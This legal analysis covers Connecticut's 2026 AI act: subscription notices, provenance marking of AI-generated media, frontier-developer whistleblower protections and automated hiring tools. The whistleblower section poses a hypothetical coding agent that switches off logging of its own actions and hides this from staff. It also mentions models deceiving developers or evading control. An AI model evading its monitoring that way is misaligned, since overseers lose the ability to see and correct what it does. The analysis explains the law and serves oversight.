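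Free services fall outside the rule because the customer must pay a "fee, remuneration or compensation of any kind". Counting personal data as compensation would stretch a section that is plainly about charging customers. People who subscribe for work are also outside the rule. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research explains that Section 46 uses the definition of a consumer in the state's data privacy law, which excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. Section 1 had covered any individual resident. A freelance designer who buys the $20 plan for client work therefore has no right to the notice. But the company will seldom know how a buyer intends to use the plan, so it would be simpler to send the notice to everyone in Connecticut who buys a personal plan.

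### The general law on automatic renewals

Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions*, by lawyers at Covington, describes the rule as the first AI-specific subscription law they have seen. It notes that the rule does not seem limited to plans that renew automatically. A one-year pass that expires without renewing would also need a first notice.

The chatbot company must also comply with Connecticut's general automatic renewal law, which covers most consumer contracts that renew automatically or continue until the customer cancels (Connecticut General Assembly, *Automatic Renewal and Continuous Services*, 2026). Businesses must disclose the recurring charges and how to cancel, and must have the customer's affirmative consent before charging for a renewal. Customers who signed up online must be able to cancel online.

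Lawmakers strengthened these rules in 2025 through Senate Bill 3, a consumer law that also covered junk fees and price gouging, CT Mirror reported. Since July 1, 2026, businesses have had to send customers an annual reminder of what they are paying for, how much and how often they pay, and how to cancel. One of the most notable changes for gyms is a one-business-day deadline for acting on cancellation requests left by voicemail, according to Palazzo, in *Connecticut's Updated Automatic Renewal Law Adds New Requirements for Fitness Operators*.

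The two laws protect customers against different things. The general law mainly protects people who forget that they are paying or find it hard to stop. In the example, the annual reminder would state the $20 charge but would not have to mention the message cap. The general law also requires notice before a material change to the renewal terms, but halving a message cap is probably not such a change. Even when notice is required, the business must only explain the change and how to cancel, and does not need a new written acceptance from the customer.

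The general law also exempts services that consist largely of audiovisual content, including the big film streaming companies. Section 1 of SB 5 would have subjected many of those companies to a stricter rule because they use AI to recommend films. Makers of AI video generators could now argue that they too provide a service consisting largely of audiovisual content, and so owe customers the AI notice but not the annual reminder or online cancellation. The argument is not very convincing, since a tool for making videos is different from a library of them, but the general law does not define the phrase.

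## Marking AI-generated images, audio and video

Since October 1, 2026, the makers of widely used AI image, audio and video generators have had to put provenance data in what their systems produce. These data, stored in the file or its metadata, show where the content came from and how it was changed. Section 15 of the act does not require a visible label, so the data help someone looking at an AI-generated photo only if that person, or the platform showing the photo, checks for them.

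The rule covers anyone who "creates, codes or otherwise produces" a generative system that has more than one million users a month and is open to the public for personal use. The maker must include provenance data that let a consumer assess whether its system created or materially altered the content. It must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to tamper with, remove or separate from the content.

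Both duties apply only as far as is "commercially and technically reasonable", so a company can argue that compliance costs too much. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the first duty as applying where "technically feasible", a stricter standard that would rule out that argument. A company with more than a million users would still struggle to make the cost argument about images, since several large image generators already attach such data.

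### How a C2PA record works

The only method the act names is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Consumers may know the standard as Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the group, explains how it works.

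1. The generator makes the picture and writes a record, called a manifest, stating that an AI system created it.
2. It calculates a short code from the picture's data and puts the code in the record. Changing the data that the code covers would produce a different code.
3. The company signs the record with a secret digital key. A certificate identifies the company as the signer.
4. The generator attaches the signed record to the image file.
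5. Anyone can open the file in a checking tool, which recalculates the code and tests the signature. The check should fail if someone has altered the record or the protected parts of the picture.

If the user later edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software can add its own signed entry to the history.

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it cannot show that the record is complete or the scene is real. A missing record shows even less, because screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A screenshot of the Hartford flood would look the same as the original and carry no trace of the generator. Section 15 lists C2PA as a way to make data hard to remove, but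 a signature mainly protects against undetected changes.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), found weaknesses in that protection. Approved checking tools, for example, need not test whether a signer's certificate has been revoked. One photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image as if it were a photo. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but one of Adobe's tools kept reporting the signature as valid, while another company's tool reported it as invalid. The paper also describes a signed image from Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Section 15 does not specify how long the data must remain readable.

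### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern of very slight changes that the generator makes to the image data. Google's SynthID works this way. Because the pattern is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or a change of format that would remove a C2PA record. But it holds much less information, and only someone with a matching decoder can read it. Skilled attackers can also remove it. Young and colleagues note that robust methods for black-and-white images are still lacking.

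Young and colleagues recommend using both a watermark and a signed record of the file's history. The watermark can carry an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the record, so a checker can recover the history after a platform has stripped it from the file.

An image's watermark and its attached record can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a test in which researchers attached a misleading record to a watermarked AI image. The public Content Credentials tool then displayed the image as human-edited, with no mention of AI, because it reads only the attached record.

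Section 15 allows either watermarks or metadata, since its definition of provenance data covers information "embedded into digital content" as well as metadata. Whether a maker must use C2PA is less clear, but the standard appears after "including, but not limited to", which suggests it is an example of a reasonable method rather than a requirement. A company that used only a strong watermark would have a decent argument that it complied, provided that consumers could read the watermark, since one that only the company's staff could detect would not let consumers assess the content.

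Some makers seemed less prepared for the duty. On September 21, ten days before it began, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, checked files from ten popular AI tools. An image from Meta AI carried unsigned metadata, which is easy to edit, but no C2PA record and no watermark that the researchers could detect with their tools. In May, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, had expressed concern about reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently, even to the output of its own AI tools. Luma's files had only a visible watermark. Unless a file also contains a hidden mark that the researchers missed, unsigned metadata or a visible watermark does not seem "difficult to tamper with, remove or disassociate".

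### What the rule leaves out

The Connecticut General Assembly limited the marking duty in several ways. It does not apply to:

- text;
- minor edits, such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, changing the brightness or colour, applying a filter, or removing background noise from audio;
- business-to-business use, sale, licensing or distribution of a generative system;
- products that solely provide video games or "interactive experiences", including ones where people browse and buy goods;
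- systems used solely for upscaling (raising an image's resolution), noise reduction or compression;
- systems that government agencies make.

Makers also do not have to reveal trade secrets or include information about an identifiable person in the data, so the record for the Hartford picture can name the generator and leave out the user.

If the user had instead uploaded a real photo of a dry street and told the system to add the water, the result would need marking, because the edit changes what the picture shows. Brightening the same photo would not count. Filters are harder to classify. The act lists them among minor edits that do not significantly change the content or its meaning, but some filters make a person look 40 years older. The exemption could cover every filter or only those with a minor effect. The narrower reading makes more sense, since otherwise a company could escape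 the rule by calling a face-swapping tool a filter. A narrow reading also makes more sense for "interactive experiences", which the act does not define. An image chatbot is interactive in the ordinary sense, but if it were exempt, the rule would cover very little.

The business exemption could matter more. Suppose a design app with 50,000 users licenses an image model from a large AI company. The licence is a business-to-business deal, and the app is far below the threshold, so it seems neither firm has to mark the images. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported that the software-developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. OpenAI seems to have improved on this voluntarily. A video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made through its developer playground in September 2026 had a C2PA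 record.

### Counting the million users

Section 15, like the subscription rule, does not specify where the million users must be, and a worldwide count is again the more likely reading. California's original law, which has similar wording, supports this reading. According to the summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), that law required the system to be publicly accessible within the state but did not limit the user count to users there.

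The act does not state whether one unusually busy month is enough to meet the user threshold. It also refers to the users of "a" generative system, so a company with three separate generators, each with 600,000 users, could argue that none of them qualifies.

### What happens when people upload the files

Section 15 places no duty on the platforms where most people see AI-generated content, unless a platform also makes a generator. A platform or the person who uploads a file may strip its provenance data. The generator's maker has complied if it used reasonable methods to make the data difficult to remove.

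The Washington Post tested whether platforms keep Content Credentials in October 2025, using a single video from Sora. Its reporters confirmed that the file had the credentials, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, but the notice was in a description they had to open and did not mention AI. A test of one video cannot establish how often platforms remove this data.

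The March 2026 audit for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* was much larger, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, but it measured whether platforms labelled the content, not whether the data survived. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested both. They asked each of their ten tools for a very realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, and got 17 files because some tools could make only one of the two. They posted the files to four platforms, except that YouTube took only the eight videos, for a total of 59 uploads, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

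| Platform | Share labelled: Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled: Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |

In September the platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. The columns are only roughly comparable because the tests used different AI tools and the second was small, so Instagram's large apparent improvement is uncertain.

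When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, but those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read remained. This fits what one would expect of watermarks, and it is a good reason for makers not to rely on C2PA alone. A year earlier, the public could not use either company's watermark detector. Only TikTok consistently added its own C2PA record to the content it had labelled.

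Part of the problem is that companies use different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from the organisation that maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, attributes Indicator's results to these differences. LinkedIn apparently read C2PA records but not the simpler metadata that Meta AI uses, while Instagram did the opposite. Pinterest read both but recognised OpenAI's C2PA records and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the C2PA standard. Section 15 refers to "the relevant standard" without specifying a version, so two makers could both follow it and still get different results on the same platform.

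These tests are also the easy case, because the researchers did not try to hide that their content was AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues separately examined posts they found by searching for topics such as war, police and migrants. They identified 43 deepfakes, realistic fakes that viewers could take for genuine, only 14 of which had a platform's AI label. Some creators may have removed the identifying data before posting or used tools that never added any.

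### California's broader law

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on August 2, 2026, two months before section 15. It originally used the same threshold of one million monthly users. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), makers had to embed hidden data giving the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier. They also had to offer users a visible label and a free public tool for checking whether content came from their system. Connecticut requires neither the label nor the tool, and does not list what the hidden data must contain. California also sets a higher standard for durability, requiring disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that any current technique can achieve this.

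California's law moved further from Connecticut's on September 30, the day before Connecticut's rule began. A new law, SB 1000, immediately removed California's million-user threshold, so even small makers must comply if Californians can use their systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). SB 1000 also rewrote the rules on detection and provenance. The August version of the bill would have dropped the visible label and replaced the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures.

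Most companies that section 15 covers therefore already had a stricter duty in California, and few are likely to build a separate, unmarked version for Connecticut. Section 15 mainly allows Connecticut's Attorney General to act without waiting for California's. The section would matter more if California weakened its law.

The larger difference concerns platforms. The September test shows that provenance information was not yet staying attached as people shared content online, although *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, predicted that it would. From January 1, 2027, a further California rule requires large platforms to look for provenance data, show users what they find and, where technically feasible, keep the data in the file. The threshold is two million monthly users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California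 AI Transparency Act including authorisation requirements enters into force*. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users add such data to genuine recordings.

Connecticut has no equivalent to California's rule, though a working group that the act created must propose legislation requiring social media platforms to signal synthetic content. Unless such a law takes effect, what Connecticut users are told will depend on whether platforms apply California's rule everywhere or only to people in California.

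## Protection for employees who report catastrophic risks at AI developers

Since October 1, 2026, section 2 of the act has barred companies that train the largest AI models from having rules or contracts that let them punish staff for certain reports, including reports of catastrophic risks. The section also requires these companies to tell the staff who handle such risks about their rights. It requires the larger of these companies to have an internal channel for anonymous reports by January 1, 2027. These duties carry their own penalty of at most $1,000 per violation, whereas most of the act's duties on businesses rely on CUTPA.

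A company can give employees the notice of their rights in two ways. It can keep a notice posted at its workplaces, give the same notice to new employees and send it periodically to remote staff. Or it can send a written notice at least once a year and get each employee to acknowledge it.

### Which companies count

A frontier developer is anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains, starts to train or intends to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a developer would need about 116 days to perform that many. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the last full calendar year, so a small lab inside a big group counts as large.

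The word "intends" could cover a start-up that has raised money for a huge training run but not yet begun it. California's equivalent, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), applies only once training has started.

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) also counts towards the total. Suppose a Hartford insurer fine-tunes a free model that another company trained with more than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that only the insurer's own computing counts, because the definition covers computing power that a person "uses, or intends to use". But the definition also includes computing power "used for original training" without limiting it to that person's own, so a literal reading could make the insurer a frontier developer.

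McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's guide to a similar Illinois law with the same two thresholds, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that law is likely to affect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* said in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be frontier developers, and that only OpenAI was a large one. Companies often keep their training figures secret, which probably explains much of the difference. It would be surprising if any company with a leading model fell below the threshold by late 2026. All of these companies presumably do business in Connecticut, since they sell subscriptions there.

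Section 2 doesn't specify whether the employee must work in Connecticut. It protects "any employee" of a frontier developer, but a court may be reluctant to apply a Connecticut employment rule to someone who lives and works in San Francisco. If section 2 applies only within the state, it may protect very few people.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the possible harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in a company's share price does not count. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis slightly misstates the threshold by referring to the death of "50 or more people", since exactly 50 would not be enough.

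The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of two things:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The definition excludes some very large harms, such as hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help, however much damage it does. It also excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and combinations with other software where the AI did not materially increase the risk.

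California, New York and Illinois add a third kind of incident, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Connecticut omits this category, but a model that escaped control and killed 50 people would often be doing something on Connecticut's list anyway. The omission could matter if an escaped model shut down a hospital's systems by accident, because it would be hard to call the deaths murder, which normally requires intent.

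The definition also has a drafting problem, because it refers to risks from a "frontier model", a term that section 2 never defines. An earlier version of the bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) used "foundation model", which the act does define, but the Senate's amendment of April 21 changed the wording. Lawmakers presumably meant a model above the 10^26 threshold. If so, a report about a smaller model from the same company, such as one specialising in biology, might not qualify for protection. California avoided this problem by using "foundation model" in its whistleblower rules.

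### Who is a "covered employee"

The new protection for reports of catastrophic risk, the notice and the anonymous channel are all for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing at least one of these risks:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
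- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer in a way that defeats the developer's control or monitoring and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Whether an employee qualifies for protection depends on their job, not on what they happen to see. Someone who only runs tests for deception should still qualify, because those tests are meant to assess what the model might do outside testing. A salesperson who happens to find the same evidence would not qualify.

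For many jobs, it is unclear whether the definition applies. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's similar definition could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The company will probably be the first to decide who is covered, when it chooses who gets the notice. A cautious company would send it to all technical staff, which costs almost nothing.

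Contractors are probably not covered, because section 2 takes its definition of an employee from an older Connecticut law, and a court has already ruled that an independent contractor was not an employee under that law. This is a serious gap because AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

### An example: a model that switches off its own monitoring

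Suppose a safety tester works from New Haven for a large frontier developer. In February 2027 she finds that a coding agent, in ordinary use inside the company, has turned off logging of its own actions and hidden this from the staff. Nobody was testing it for deception. Her managers decide to keep using the agent.

The tester is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of deception. Her report is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activity poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Evading monitoring is not on Connecticut's list of incidents, so she needs to link it to something that is on the list. She could reasonably fear a cyberattack that might cause more than $1 billion in damage if the agent had also been probing a power company's networks, but probably not if it had only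 hidden some failed software tests.

She can still use the anonymous channel in the second case, because it requires only a good-faith belief, but she has no protection if the company identifies her. Identifying her may not be difficult in a team of six, and section 2 does not forbid the company from trying. The Institute for Law & AI noticed the same mismatch in California's law between who can use the channel and who is protected.

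After an employee reports a risk, the company must give her "reasonable updates" on its investigation and the actions it has taken, so it needs a way to message employees who report anonymously. It must also share the report and the updates with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If she accuses an officer, such as the head of research, the company must leave that officer out, but it may still share the report with other officers who work closely with the accused.

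If the company then dismisses her, the wording of section 2 causes another problem, because it prohibits any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that lets the company retaliate, rather than retaliation itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the section the same way, but *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes it as a ban on retaliation itself. The company could argue that it had no such policy and made a one-off decision. The Attorney General could reply that dismissing her enforced a contract that allowed dismissal for any reason. The reply seems stronger, since the protection would be nearly useless if a company could avoid it by not writing anything down, but the legislature could have settled the point by prohibiting retaliation directly.

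### What the older whistleblower law adds

Connecticut already had a whistleblower law for all employees, section 31-51m of the state's general statutes. Under the Connecticut General Statutes' *Protection of employee who discloses employer's illegal activities or unethical practices* (2023), an employer may not punish an employee for reporting an actual or suspected violation of law to a "public body", meaning a state, local or federal agency or official. The law also protects employees whom a public body asks to take part in an investigation. Section 2 of SB 5 prohibits frontier developers from having policies that allow punishment for such reporting or participation, and this prohibition protects all their employees, not only covered ones.

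The table shows how the two laws would apply to the tester.

| Where she reports | Section 2 | Section 31-51m |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the anonymous channel | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger | Not protected |
| A government agency, about suspected lawbreaking | Protected | Protected, and she can sue |
| A government agency, about a danger that breaks no law | Probably protected, on the same condition as an internal report | Not protected |
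| A journalist | Unclear, because section 2 does not specify who must receive the report | Not protected |

CBIA, the state's main business lobby, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* to adding AI rules to existing employee protections. The second row supports that objection, but the first and third rows do not. A dangerous model may not break any law, and an employee's first warning will often go to a manager, so the older law would not cover many of the most important reports.

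The older law is still the only one of the two that expressly lets an employee sue. She must first use any administrative remedies, then sue within 90 days of the punishment or the final administrative decision, whichever is later. She can get back her job and any lost pay and benefits. The court may also award legal costs, but not damages for distress. If the company gives a legitimate reason for dismissing her, she must produce strong evidence that the reason is a pretext. In California, once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

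An employee who reported only internally might instead sue for wrongful discharge, which Connecticut courts sometimes allow when a dismissal violates an important public policy. The main obstacle is the Supreme Court of Connecticut's decision in *Burnham v. Karl & Gelb, P.C.* (2000). Carole Burnham, who managed a dental office, complained anonymously to the state dental association about unsanitary practices and lost her job 17 days later. The court held that section 31-51m did not protect her, because the association was not a public body, and that she could not sue for wrongful discharge, because federal workplace safety law already offered a remedy, even though only the US labor secretary could take that case to court.

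A frontier developer would argue that the Attorney General's power to enforce section 2 has the same effect. The tester could answer that section 2 makes its remedies "cumulative" with any others and, unlike several other parts of the act, does not rule out a private right of action. She could also point out that federal law gave Burnham a formal complaint procedure, which section 2 lacks. The outcome is hard to predict. She might also have a claim under Connecticut General Statutes' *Liability of employer for discipline or discharge of employee* (2019), which makes employers liable for punishing constitutionally protected speech unless it substantially interferes with the employee's work or working relationships.

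So an employee who wants to be able to sue is safer reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency than using the channel that section 2 creates. This is an odd incentive, since companies and lawmakers presumably both want problems raised internally first.

### California, New York and Illinois

The other three states require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but Connecticut requires neither. These requirements are in California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

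| | Connecticut | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents to the state | None | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the frontier law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
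| Updates to an anonymous reporter | "Reasonable" | Monthly | Not required | Monthly |
| Highest penalty for breaking the framework or reporting rules | No such rules | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Highest state penalty for retaliation | $1,000 | $10,000 | Not in this law | Not in this law |

These duties also help whistleblowers. If the tester's company broke its own published framework, it would violate California law, and any employee in California would be protected if they reported the violation to the authorities. Connecticut doesn't require a framework, so employees there would have no such violation to report. If the agent's deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it to California within 15 days, but Connecticut officials might never learn of it unless an employee came forward.

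New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and dangers that threaten even one person. Illinois also has a general whistleblower law, which the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5561* extended to reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Employees in both states may be better off than those in Connecticut, who must believe that more than 50 people or $1 billion are at stake to be protected under SB 5.

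Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard and does not include Connecticut's. This seems fair, because a company that already has an anonymous channel for California needs few changes for Connecticut, and monthly updates should easily satisfy Connecticut's requirement for "reasonable" ones.

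### Whether a $1,000 penalty matters

A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 in just over a minute. Even if a court treated each missing notice as a separate violation, a company that failed to notify 200 employees would owe at most $200,000. California's $1 million figure applies to its framework and reporting rules, so the contrast with Connecticut's $1,000 is a little misleading. The Institute for Law & AI considers even California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation far too low to deter a large developer, and expects employee lawsuits to be a stronger deterrent.

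Connecticut's Attorney General can also ask the Superior Court in Hartford for an injunction or other equitable relief. The court could order a company to set up its reporting channel, withdraw a policy, or perhaps reinstate an employee. The company would have to comply even while it appealed. If the state wins, the company must also pay the state's investigation, expert witness and legal costs. In a dispute about whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, those costs could be hundreds of times the penalty.

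State enforcement is probably enough to make companies provide the notices and the reporting channel, which are cheap and which few companies would fight a court case to avoid. It is less likely to prevent retaliation, because a company that badly wants to silence someone may accept the penalty, and the state has to learn of the case and choose to bring it. A tester earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for a year could claim 300 times the maximum penalty in lost pay, but only if she had the right to sue.

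## Automated tools in hiring, promotion and dismissal

Sections 7 to 14 of the act deal with software that helps employers decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. Since October 1, 2026, employers have not been able to use their reliance on such software as a defence against discrimination complaints. From October 1, 2027, they must also give people written notice before making a decision in which the software is a substantial factor.

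Suppose a hospital in Bridgeport advertises for a billing clerk and 300 people apply. Software from an outside vendor compares each CV with the job description and gives it a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter reads the 20 CVs with the highest scores, and nobody at the hospital reads the other 280. The recruiter then interviews five people and hires one.

### What counts as an automated employment tool

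The definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a "substantial factor" in making or materially influencing an employment-related decision. The technology does not have to be AI, so a formula that awards points for years of experience could qualify.

A substantial factor is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in Connecticut. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) notes that the act does not define "meaningfully alters", so how an employer uses a tool will matter more than its label. The hospital's ranking clearly meets the test for the 280 people whose CVs nobody read. It is less clear for the top 20, because the recruiter may have ignored the scores once she had their CVs. But the hospital has to give notice before it knows who will be in the top 20, so it should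 notify all 300.

If the recruiter read every CV and used the software only to remove duplicates, that use would be "incidental" and the act would not cover it. If she read all 300 CVs in order of score, the hospital could argue that her own judgement decided the outcome, but seeing a score of 35 at the top of a CV could easily influence her.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition during the spring. An early April draft covered any output that had more than a trivial effect on the outcome, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis. It listed examples including CV screening, targeted job advertisements and the analysis of faces or voices in online interviews. The final act omits these examples, but CV screening and interview scoring still fit its general definition. Software that only chooses who sees a job advertisement probably does not, partly because lawmakers also removed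 "recruit" from the list of decisions.

An employment-related decision is one that an employer makes from someone's personal data about:

- hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal;
- renewing a person's employment;
- selection for training or an apprenticeship;
- tenure, or the terms, privileges or conditions of employment, which would include pay.

The Act does not cover decisions that make only a minor difference to someone's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments. It also excludes decisions about workplace health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. Some summaries overlook the scheduling exclusion. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) lists scheduling algorithms among the covered tools, and Brody and Associates' *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* (2026) includes scheduling among the covered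 decisions.

The exclusion for productivity monitoring is the hardest to apply. Suppose the hospital also has software that counts how many insurance claims each clerk processes per hour. The hospital can decide to monitor its clerks this way without giving notice. But if it then dismisses the three slowest, that is a decision to discharge them, which the act expressly covers. The hospital could argue that the dismissals were decisions "with respect to" productivity monitoring. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt one of the most obvious uses of software in dismissals.

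### November 2026: no defence, but no notice either

Suppose the hospital fills the job in November 2026. Half of the 300 applicants are women, but the top 20 includes five women and 15 men. So 3% of the women and 10% of the men reached the recruiter. If the ranking had nothing to do with sex, a top 20 with five or fewer women would occur about 2% of the time.

A woman ranked 140th could complain to the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state agency that handles discrimination complaints, and might later be able to go to court. The hospital could not defend itself by saying that the software made the choice. It could still argue that she ranked low because she lacked a qualification the job required, since that is a reason for the decision and not just the use of a tool. But it would first have to know why the software scored her low, and a hospital that bought the software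 from a vendor may not know.

The change in the law is probably small, because Connecticut employers were already responsible for their hiring decisions. According to an employers' guide on Mondaq, they remain responsible even if a vendor supplied the tool, and even if the discrimination is a "disparate impact", meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. The April draft would have specifically banned using a tool in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Under the final act, someone alleging such an effect has to rely on the older, general ban on discrimination.

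Lawmakers added the no-defence rule only to the two bans on discrimination by employers, one covering traits such as race, age, sex and disability, and the other covering sexual orientation and civil union status. They did not add it to the neighbouring rules for employment agencies, unions and job advertisements. If a recruitment agency had ranked the 300 applicants, it might argue that lawmakers meant to let it use this defence. That argument is weak because the law never gave agencies such a defence, but lawmakers could have ruled it out with one more sentence.

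The commission or court "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing or similar efforts to avoid discrimination, including how good, effective, recent and broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. If the vendor tested the current version in September, found that it ranked women too low, and fixed the problem, the evidence would help the hospital. A test of a 2023 version would help much less. If the hospital had seen the September results and kept using the unfixed version, the evidence would count against it. Faegre Drinker describes testing as a possible "mitigating factor", which covers only the first case.

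The April draft would have required the commission or court to consider evidence of testing "or lack of evidence". Under the final act, they "may" consider evidence of testing, and the reference to a lack of evidence is gone. California's civil rights regulations list almost the same factors but expressly treat a lack of testing as relevant. A complainant in Connecticut can presumably still point out that an employer never tested its tool, but the wording gives her less support.

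Proskauer thinks the provision gives employers an incentive to test for bias. This is true of employers that expect good results, but one that fears bad results might avoid testing, because it creates a record that a complainant could use. Data protection law should not be much of an obstacle to testing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Connecticut amended its general privacy law in 2025 to let companies use personal data internally for this purpose.

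The main weakness in November 2026 is that the woman may never learn that software ranked her, because the act does not require the hospital to tell her until October 2027. The act removes a defence to a complaint, but for the first year many applicants will not know they could make one.

### November 2027: a written notice before the decision

Suppose the hospital advertises a similar job a year later, uses the same software and again gets 300 applications. It must now give each applicant a written notice with six items before it makes a decision. The table shows what it might write, with an invented product name.

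| Required item | The hospital's notice |
|---|---|
| That the employer has deployed an automated employment tool | We use software to help us select applicants |
| The tool's purpose and the nature of the decision | The software ranks CVs. Our recruiter reads the top 20 and decides whom to interview and hire |
| The tool's trade name | ExampleRank |
| The categories of personal data, and how they will be assessed | Work history, qualifications and skills, which the software compares with the job description, giving most weight to recent billing experience |
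| The sources of the data | Your CV and application form |
| Contact information for the employer | The recruitment office's email address and phone number |

An applicant would benefit most from knowing that the recruiter reads only 20 CVs, but the act doesn't clearly require the hospital to disclose this. A vaguer description, such as "the software assists our recruiters", might be enough to state the tool's purpose.

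The act sets no minimum period between the notice and the decision, so the hospital could put the notice on the application form and rank the CV a second later. That could leave applicants little chance to respond or ask questions before it is too late, although LexBlog argues that the timing of the notice lets them do so. Applicants also have no right under these sections to refuse the ranking, see their score, correct a mistake or have a person read their CV.

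The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis, published the day after the Senate vote, wrongly says that the six items are required "if the decision is not adverse". The act contains no such limit, and it would make little sense, because the hospital has to send the notice before it knows whom it will reject. The phrase probably comes from the April draft, which had a separate rule for adverse decisions. Lawmakers dropped that rule, which would have required employers to give the main reasons for a rejection and to let people check and correct data that they had not supplied themselves.

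The notice duty applies to an employer that "deploys" a tool, meaning puts it into use, on or after October 1, 2027. The better reading is that this covers each new use of a tool, including software bought earlier, such as the hospital's 2025 purchase. Section 10 suggests as much, because it refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about a particular employee or applicant. The hospital might also argue that a tool is put into use only once, so older tools are exempt for as long as employers keep them. But employers could then avoid the notice by installing their software in September 2027.

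Section 9 has a separate, simpler rule for tools meant to interact with people. The employer must make sure applicants or employees are told in plain language that they are interacting with such a tool, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The CV ranking probably doesn't trigger this rule, because applicants only fill in a form. If the hospital used an AI voice to conduct first interviews by phone, it would have to disclose this. It would also have to send the written notice if the results affected who got the job.

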